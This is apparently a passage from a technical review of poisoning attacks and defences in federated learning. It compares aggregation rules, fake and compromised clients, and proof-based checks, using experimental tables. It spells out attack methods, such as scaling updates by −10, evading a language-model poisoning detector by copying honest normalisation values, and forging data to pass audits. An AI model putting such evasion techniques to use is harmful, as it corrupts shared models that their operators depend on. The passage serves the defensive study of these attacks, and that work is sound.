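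Whether fake clients are a realistic threat depends on the system's size and how well it verifies participants. To match the main MPAF tests, an attacker would need 1,000 fake clients in a service with 10,000 users, but 100 million in one with a billion users. Shejwalkar and colleagues had explicitly assumed that deployed systems keep fake accounts out, and wrote that a provider who cannot do so should fix that before using federated learning. The disagreement between the two papers is therefore less about aggregation rules than about account checks, which neither tested.

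In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) compared attackers who add fake clients with attackers who compromise real ones. They accept that large services such as Gboard can exclude fake clients, but think applications built on third-party software may not. They also tested a mixed attack, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients and uses their data to make synthetic data for many fake ones.

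In the CIFAR-10 tests, 1,000 clients held heterogeneous data and the server drew 25 per round. The table shows the accuracy loss in percentage points when 10% of clients were attackers.

| Rule | Accuracy, no attack | Fake clients only | One compromised, 110 fake | 100 compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 83.7% | 39.8 | 54.2 | 55.8 |
| Median | 76.1% | 27.0 | 42.5 | 43.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.4% | 1.3 | 35.2 | 49.3 |
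| Norm clipping, limit 0.5 | 78.9% | 26.3 | 29.4 | 37.1 |
| Norm clipping, limit 2 | 83.7% | 58.0 | 73.7 | 73.7 |

One compromised client combined with 110 fake ones did nearly as much damage to the trimmed mean and the median as 100 compromised clients did. Mozaffari and colleagues estimate that the first attack would cost $111 and the second $10,000. Both figures depend on assumed prices, but the gap would remain large under quite different assumptions.

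Norm clipping was sufficient at 1% but failed badly at 10%. With a limit of 2, accuracy was no better than random guessing in the last two columns. The stricter limit of 0.5 reduced the damage but lowered accuracy by almost 5 points when nobody attacked. A fixed limit also becomes less useful as training goes on. In the test with fake clients and a limit of 0.5, honest updates shrank below the limit as the model converged, while malicious ones stayed at it and gained influence, most visibly after round 1,500 of 2,000. A limit that shrank along with the honest updates should reduce this advantage.

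The task made as much difference as the type of attacker. On FEMNIST, 10% compromised clients reduced accuracy by between 4.9 and 8.8 points under the same five rules. A loss measured on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of the loss a service with an easier task should expect.

### Attackers who do not communicate

*XFED* removes the need for malicious clients to coordinate. Each one computes its update from its own data and the global models it receives, without contacting the others or knowing the server's aggregation rule. The sceptics also count coordination as an obstacle for the attacker, because a network of hijacked devices that exchange messages is difficult to maintain and easier to detect.

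With 20% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, the stronger version of the attack lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by 51.2 points, about as much as Fang and colleagues' coordinated attack did in the same tests. On Fashion-MNIST it lowered accuracy by 19.0 points, slightly more than theirs did. Multi-Krum lost less accuracy, 21.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.9 on Fashion-MNIST, and FLTrust lost only 8.8 and 1.8 points.

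Coordination thus seems to matter less than the sceptics supposed, but these results don't answer their main objection. In a system with a million phones, 20% is still 200,000. *XFED* suggests that malware could spread that far unnoticed. This is conceivable, but the paper only cites past malware campaigns as precedents and doesn't estimate how many participants in a federated system one could reach. It tested attacker shares down to 1%, and on MNIST a 5% share was enough to defeat five newer defences, which included FLAME but not the trimmed mean.

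*XFED* also shows how poorly results carry over from one laboratory set-up to another. With 20% fake clients on CIFAR-10, MPAF lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 8.3 points in *XFED*'s tests and by 51.2 points in those of Mozaffari and colleagues. *XFED* used 50 genuine clients with similar data, all taking part in every round, while Mozaffari and colleagues drew 25 per round from a large group with heterogeneous data. The two studies also used different networks and measured accuracy differently, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

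### Small groups of organisations

A share of 20% needs no botnet when the clients are hospitals or banks. In a group of five, it is a single member.

Shejwalkar and colleagues recognise that such groups may have as few as two members, but consider model poisoning impractical there because the members have signed contracts, professionals maintain their systems, and an attacker would risk prosecution. They tested only data poisoning by the organisations' customers, in a group of 50 organisations, and found no meaningful effect even under plain averaging. Their argument against model poisoning depends on the members' motives and security, so it is less reassuring when members compete with one another or one has weak security.

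Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) studied a group of this size in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*. Four simulated fleet operators, each with data on 50 engines, trained a small network to predict how many flight cycles an engine has left and whether it is about to fail. Two operators had engines with one type of fault, and the other two had engines with two types. All four operators took part in all 50 rounds, and the researchers repeated the attack tests with five random seeds.

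With four clients, the trimmed mean and the median are the same rule, so comparing them tests only one defence. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the other two, which gives the median.

When two of the four clients colluded, both defences failed as completely as having no defence. No rule is guaranteed to work when half the clients are malicious. Each malicious client multiplied its honest update by −10. If the honest values in a coordinate are 1 and 1.2 and the malicious ones are −10 and −12, the server drops −12 and 1.2 and averages the other two to get −4.5.

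Krum was the only rule tested that withstood this attack. Baruch and colleagues had found Krum the worst of the rules they compared, probably because their attackers sent different kinds of updates. With four clients and one assumed attacker, Krum scores each update only by its distance to its nearest neighbour. Multiplying the two malicious updates by −10 also multiplied the distance between them by ten, so the two honest updates were likely to be the closest pair. Krum would have picked a malicious update if the two had been identical, as in Baruch and colleagues' attack. Mitra and colleagues themselves point out that Krum's guarantee requires at least five clients, even against one attacker.

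A single malicious client could also make the model report failing engines as healthy whenever one temperature sensor gave an unusually low reading. Under weighted averaging, this targeted attack succeeded 94.9% of the time, with no statistically significant change in accuracy on ordinary data. Krum reduced the success rate by an order of magnitude. Combining Krum with a separate output layer for each operator reduced it to 2.8% but slightly lowered accuracy.

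An organisation weighing the risk can also compare federated training with training alone. Without any attack, weighted averaging gave a typical error of 17.95 cycles, no better than the 17.92 that operators averaged on their own. Pooling all the data would have given 13.77. Separate output layers reduced the error to 15.02, so members of this group gained from cooperating only after they changed the model's design.

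### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Krum's success against the enlarged updates depended on the attack not being designed for Krum. Many tests of defences have this weakness. A low loss under a fixed set of attacks shows only that those attacks fail. A better-informed attacker could do at least as much damage, and possibly more.

In the table above, Multi-Krum lost 1.3 points to fake clients that ignored the server's rule and 49.3 points to an equal share of compromised clients that chose their updates to suit the rule. Part of the difference comes from the compromised clients' access to real data. Even so, a study that used only the first attack would have ranked Multi-Krum far ahead of the trimmed mean, although the two rules' losses were within seven points of each other under the second.

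*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested a new defence on language models trained from scratch with 200 clients. Up to 40% of the clients were malicious and trained on text in which they had replaced the correct target words with wrong ones. To detect them, the server examines only the parameters of the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network. It compares each client's changes to these parameters with the most recent changes from all the clients it has seen, then checks whether the current clients fall into one group or two. If there are two, it keeps the group that deviates less.

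With 40% malicious clients, FedLNS gave lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than six other defences, by up to 18.57%. This held for all three types of model and for both similar and heterogeneous data. The malicious clients trained normally on bad data and did not try to hide the traces. Li and colleagues exclude fake identities and attackers who shape their normalisation parameters to look honest. An attacker who writes its own update could copy honest values into those few parameters and poison the rest, much as Guo and colleagues' attack keeps most of an update honest to deceive FLTrust. The results are therefore good evidence that FedLNS works against corrupted training data, but almost no evidence about how well it works against model poisoning.

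Centred clipping and the sign check against PoisonedFL also looked effective until someone designed attacks against them. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr set a better example by attacking their own divide-and-conquer filter.

Designing such an attack takes skill, so a researcher's failure to break a defence does not prove that nobody can. When the attacker's share is small, an operator can rely more firmly on the bound on clipped updates, which holds however skilled the attacker is. If the share really is 0.1% and the weights are equal, even a perfectly adapted attacker can contribute on average at most a thousandth of the clipping limit per round. The bound gives less protection in small groups, since one member of a group of four can contribute a quarter of the limit.

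## Checks that use evidence beyond the updates

When half the clients send 0 and half send 1, as in the earlier case, the server might be able to tell which half is honest by testing both models on a few trusted examples. Trusted examples could also help in the ambiguous case where eighty clients send 0 and twenty send 1, but only if some of the examples resemble the unusual data that honest clients sending 1 would hold.

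A server can get outside evidence from test data, the inner workings of the submitted models, known facts about the clients' data, or cryptographic proofs of what a client computed. FLTrust already uses such evidence when it compares updates with one trained on trusted data. These checks require the server to hold trusted data, learn something about the clients' data, or make someone do much more computation.

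### Newer rules that still rely on the updates

Tests of the updates alone have improved, but other evidence is still needed. In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked several newer defences that clip or filter updates. Under centred clipping, with 10% of clients malicious, the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66% to 11% if those clients could see the honest updates and to 14% if they could not. In the same setting, Baruch and colleagues' older attack, a small shared shift, left accuracy at 49%, so testing against that attack alone would have made the defence look much safer.

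Tightening the clipping limit helped on Fashion-MNIST, an easy task. With the tightest limit, accuracy stayed at 73% or more with 20% malicious clients, compared with 81% without an attack. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, the same limit kept accuracy down to 12% even without an attack, barely better than guessing.

These figures may understate how effective centred clipping can be. Yang and colleagues' formula measures an update's length from zero, not from the previous aggregate, and leaves out client momentum. It is therefore closer to ordinary norm clipping than to the full method of Karimireddy and colleagues.

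The other attacks in the study planted errors on chosen inputs. Against FLAME, with 10% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, they succeeded up to 79% of the time while ordinary accuracy stayed near its usual level. Another defence combines momentum with a search for the most compact group of clients. On Fashion-MNIST, attacks against it succeeded 1% of the time with 10% malicious clients, but 99% of the time with 20% for the best-informed attacker.

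### Testing the submitted models on trusted data

Fang and colleagues proposed two ways to reject updates using a small validation set. For each client, the server computes the aggregate with and without that client's update, then compares the two models' error rates in one method and their losses in the other. It removes the m clients whose updates increase the error rate or loss the most, then aggregates the rest with its usual rule. The server has to know m, or at least an upper limit on it.

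They tested both versions on MNIST with 100 validation examples and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious and unable to see the honest updates. The table shows error rates for logistic regression. Each attack column names the rule the attacker assumed, which was not always the rule in use.

| Server's rule | No attack | Attack designed for Krum | Attack designed for trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
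| Trimmed mean, error-based rejection | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Trimmed mean, loss-based rejection | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Median | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Median, error-based rejection | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Median, loss-based rejection | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Krum, error-based rejection | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Krum, loss-based rejection | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.14 |

Loss-based rejection completely undid the attack on the trimmed mean. Comparing error rates achieved little, probably because 100 examples are too few. The error rate can only move in steps of one percentage point, and one client in 100 rarely changes the aggregate enough to flip a prediction. The loss also depends on the model's confidence, so it responds to much smaller changes.

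Krum's error remained very high even with loss-based rejection. The attack on Krum uses almost identical malicious updates, which probably explains the failure. If the server leaves one out, Krum picks another, so the loss hardly changes and every malicious client looks harmless. Combining both kinds of rejection still left an error of 0.48.

The server can also remove honest clients. Under the attack designed for Krum, every form of rejection made the trimmed mean and the median slightly worse, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the loss of honest updates. They also warn that rejection makes the model learn more slowly from new kinds of data, because an update based on such data may look harmful on the old validation set.

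Very large updates can defeat error-based rejection when the server uses a plain average. If several clients each send an update big enough to ruin the model, removing any one of them leaves it ruined, so no client appears to make a difference. The loss can still change when a client is removed, unless the numbers grow too large for the computer to represent. The server can avoid both problems by using a trimmed mean with a large enough b, or by limiting the norm of each update before the test.

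### Grouping clients by loss

A server can instead test each client's model separately. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), the server computes each model's loss on trusted data, splits the models into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, and averages the low-loss group. The server does not need to know how many clients are malicious, and the method can work with only one honest client.

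They support this with a short argument for the case where the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss on the trusted data. Suppose every model's loss on the trusted data is within δ of its loss on the whole population. The chosen model does at least as well on the trusted data as every honest one, so its population loss is at most 2δ above the honest clients' average, whatever the malicious clients send. The argument doesn't cover the experiments, where the server averaged a group of models that may include malicious ones.

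In the experiments, five of ten clients turned malicious at round 15 of 50. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the rounds after the attack began.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, reversed labels | CIFAR-10, reversed updates | Fashion-MNIST, reversed labels | MNIST, reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-based clustering | 64.9 | 65.5 | 88.7 | 98.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 65.1 | 65.5 | 43.1 | 49.8 |
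| Trimmed mean | 33.2 | 1.7 | 37.2 | 34.7 |
| Plain average | 31.8 | 1.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 |

The gap between 64.9% and 33.2% is not a fair measure of trimming, because trimming is not designed for an attacker share of one half and the server dropped only two values at each end. The comparison does show what trusted data can add at that share, where no rule based on updates alone has a guarantee. Multi-Krum matched the clustering method on CIFAR-10, but it was given the number of attackers, and it failed on the other two data sets.

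For CIFAR-10, the server had about 5,000 trusted images, as many as each client had. The clients' data were also alike, so honest models had similar losses. If the clients' data varied more, an honest hospital with unusual patients could fall into the high-loss group because the server's examples came from ordinary patients.

Kritharakis and colleagues tested malicious clients that acted independently. Testing models one at a time may miss a small shift shared by several malicious clients. In the million-parameter example, honest and malicious updates are all at a distance of 10 from the honest mean. If training has almost finished, so that this mean is close to zero, and the loss rises equally fast in every direction, all the models have the same loss. Sorting them by loss then can't separate the malicious models from the honest ones.

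Comparing aggregates with and without each client works better in this example. With ten malicious clients out of 50, the plain average is at a squared distance of about 5.6 from the best model. Leaving out an honest client raises this to 5.8, and leaving out a malicious one lowers it to 5.0. The difference is small, so a server with few validation examples might not be able to measure it.

### Looking inside the models

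Wu and colleagues' method, FedGraM, needs only one trusted example per class. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before choosing a class. A well-trained network gives inputs from different classes clearly different embeddings, while a damaged one tends to give them embeddings that are harder to tell apart.

The server feeds its examples to each submitted model, scales the embeddings to length 1, and computes the cosine between every pair. The model's score is the square root of the sum of all the squared cosines. With ten classes, the score is √10 (about 3.2) if all the embeddings are perpendicular and 10 if they are all identical. The server drops the 30% of models with the highest scores and averages the rest.

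The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 15% of 500 clients were malicious and the server drew 50 clients per round. Each figure is the best accuracy during training.

| Rule | Baruch and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 48.8 | 57.5 | 50.8 |
| Rejection by effect on accuracy | 62.4 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| FedGraM | 72.6 | 73.9 | 73.1 |

FedGraM's lead shrinks when there are fewer attackers. With 5% malicious clients, the trimmed mean reached between 65.6% and 70.7% accuracy under the same attacks. Wu and colleagues chose the 30% cut after finding that malicious models stayed within that part of the ranking under one attack. In their tests, dropping 20% was sometimes too little, and dropping 40% lowered accuracy.

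FedGraM needs only one example per class, but in a hospital network each example might be a real patient's record. Wu and colleagues suggest that one of the data owners could act as the server, or the clients could contribute to a shared public set. Either way, some classes may be missing, and with an incomplete set FedGraM failed against the Min-Sum attack on all three data sets they tried.

Another experiment tested attackers who trained their models to score well on the embeddings without learning to classify anything. On CIFAR-10 with similar client data, this cut accuracy to 22.0%. When the server applied a trimmed mean to the models that passed, accuracy was 72.3%. The malicious models that passed the embedding test differed enough from honest ones for trimming to limit their effect. An attacker trying to pass both checks would presumably have to make smaller changes, but the experiment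 did not test this.

### Checking the data instead of the model

In some industries, the server can use known constraints on the data that a forger would also have to satisfy. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the physics of water treatment. The change in a tank's level must match inflow minus outflow, and a pump moves water when it is running and none when it is stopped.

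They simulated ten plants by dividing up the records of one water-treatment testbed. The plants jointly trained a model to raise an alarm when sensor readings look abnormal. Three plants were malicious and trained on false or misleading readings so that the model would treat certain attacks on a plant as normal operation. This is targeted poisoning, so the losses below are percentage-point drops in the detection rate for those attacks, not in overall accuracy.

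The trimmed mean admitted only 34% of the malicious updates but still lost 5.2 to 5.3 points under three of the four data attacks and 1.4 under the fourth. Weighted averaging lost 6.0 to 8.6 points. A five-point loss matters because detection was already poor. Under weighted averaging, a model trained only by the honest plants flagged about 20% of the readings in the targeted attacks.

The server trimmed too few values, dropping two at each end when there were three malicious clients, so one malicious value could survive, as in the earlier ten-client example. One in three is close to the reported 34%. The results therefore show how trimming fails when b is smaller than m, but are weaker evidence about a server that sets b correctly. Krum admitted no malicious updates and still lost 9.2 points, because it relies on a single client's update each time, so a loss under a robust rule is not always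 due to the poison.

An operator watching overall performance would not have noticed the poisoning. Under weighted averaging, the model's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.771 with honest plants alone and 0.773 after one of the poisoning attacks.

The data check rejects a client's batch if more than 1% of its rows break any of nine physical rules, which Nijsse and colleagues derived from clean records. No honest client exceeded 0.51%, and the check rejected every fabricated batch in the poisoning tests. But it also admitted every client that trained on honest data and then altered its update. The server had only its aggregation rule to defend against those clients, and the trimmed mean and the median lost 4 to 7 points.

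Real recordings are harder to reject than invented ones. When malicious clients replayed real recordings of past attacks, 3 of 60 batches passed. After the clients adjusted the readings to fit the check's nine rules, 38 of 60 passed. The adjustment also weakened the poison, and across five aggregation rules the check removed 78% of the damage from replays. When the check used only five of its own rules, 51 of the 60 adjusted batches passed, and the check removed no significant damage beyond the reduction caused by the adjustment.

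The method needs data with firm physical relationships and enough meters to measure them. On a second water network, where the flow to consumers was unmetered, the rules covered 3 of 14 recorded attacks. On a boiler and steam-turbine system, the rules were so weak that every batch passed. Equivalent rules for photographs or typed messages are hard to think of.

The server would have to see the readings to check them directly. Nijsse and colleagues avoid exposing them by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The client first publishes a short code that commits it to its batch of 1,024 rows. The verifier then picks 32 rows at random, and the client proves that at most one of them breaks a rule. The proof takes 12 seconds to produce and about 0.3 seconds to verify.

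A sample of 32 rows is enough to catch crude forgeries. A batch passes if at most one sampled row breaks a rule. If 23% of the batch's rows break a rule, as in one replayed batch, it passes about 0.2% of the time. If an attacker reduces that share to 0.68%, it passes about 98% of the time.

But the protocol does not check that the update was computed from the batch. A client can prove that it holds an honest batch and then send an update computed from other data or written by hand. Nijsse and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to future work.

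### What a proof of computation establishes

In the 2026 scheme of Lesaignoux and colleagues, the server proves that it applied its cosine filter correctly and averaged the remaining updates. A dishonest server then cannot secretly drop one hospital's update or replace another's. Outsiders who verify the proof do not learn which clients the server excluded, so an attacker gets less feedback about how close its update came to the filter's threshold.

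Proving that the server applied the filter correctly does not make the filter more accurate. If a malicious update is similar enough to the sum of all the clients' parameters, it passes the filter and the proof is still valid. On handwritten characters under the Min-Sum attack, the filter classified about 91% of clients correctly when 10% were malicious and 81% when 40% were.

Making the filter easy to prove reduced accuracy somewhat. Averaged over six attacks and three data sets, accuracy ended 2.7 points below that of weighted averaging without an attack. The gap was 1.8 points for an earlier filter by some of the same researchers, which is too complex to prove efficiently, and 2.8 points for the median. The proofs also take up hundreds of megabytes.

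Nijsse and colleagues cite two schemes, RoFL and ACORN, that let clients prove that a hidden update respects a norm limit. The server can therefore enforce a norm limit under secure aggregation, but this gives only the same protection as ordinary clipping.

A proof about the training itself would restrict an attacker much more, because it would show that the update came from running the prescribed steps on a fixed dataset, starting from the current model. The attacker could then no longer choose the numbers in its update directly, which is how nearly all the untargeted attacks described so far work.

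A client that must prove it trained correctly could still choose its data. Suppose a model has one parameter, currently 1, and each client moves it a tenth of the way towards the average of its own data. A client whose data average 3 sends 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2. A client that wants to send −0.2 can invent data that average −1, carry out the step as prescribed, and prove that it did. The proof might also confirm that the client processed 9,000 examples, but not that the examples are real. Hardware that certifies which program a client ran has the same limitation.

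Forcing attackers to poison their data instead of writing their updates directly would still greatly limit untargeted poisoning. Fang and colleagues compared their own attack, which writes the updates directly, with a data poisoning attack that took ten days to compute on a graphics card. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the data poisoning raised the trimmed mean's error on MNIST from 0.12 to 0.13 at most. Writing the updates directly raised it to 0.27, even though those attackers could not see the honest clients' data and the data poisoners could. The restriction may help much less against targeted poisoning, since false readings alone were enough to make the water plants' model miss chosen attacks.

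Proofs of complete training still require too much computation for most uses. The check on 32 rows of water data requires about 300,000 arithmetic constraints, whereas Nijsse and colleagues estimate that a single iteration of training requires billions. Proving a statement about the finished model takes less computation. In *ZKP-FedEval* (2025), clients prove that the shared model's loss on their own data is below a threshold without revealing the data or the exact loss. But a malicious client can choose data that produce whatever result it wants.

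The server could also audit clients by repeating some of their training. Suppose it audits each client in a random 5% of rounds. A client that cheats in all of 100 rounds has a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of escaping detection, while one that cheats once has a 95% chance. Audits would therefore work best against attacks that build up slowly, provided the same clients keep participating.

However, the auditor needs the client's raw data, which federated learning is supposed to keep private, and must closely reproduce the client's computing environment. *OPFL* (2026) tries to make such audits private. Clients commit to evidence of their training before they know whether they will be audited, and the verifier judges discrepancies in the gradients against a boundary found by experiment. If that boundary has to allow for ordinary differences between computers, a small enough shift might pass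 the audit.
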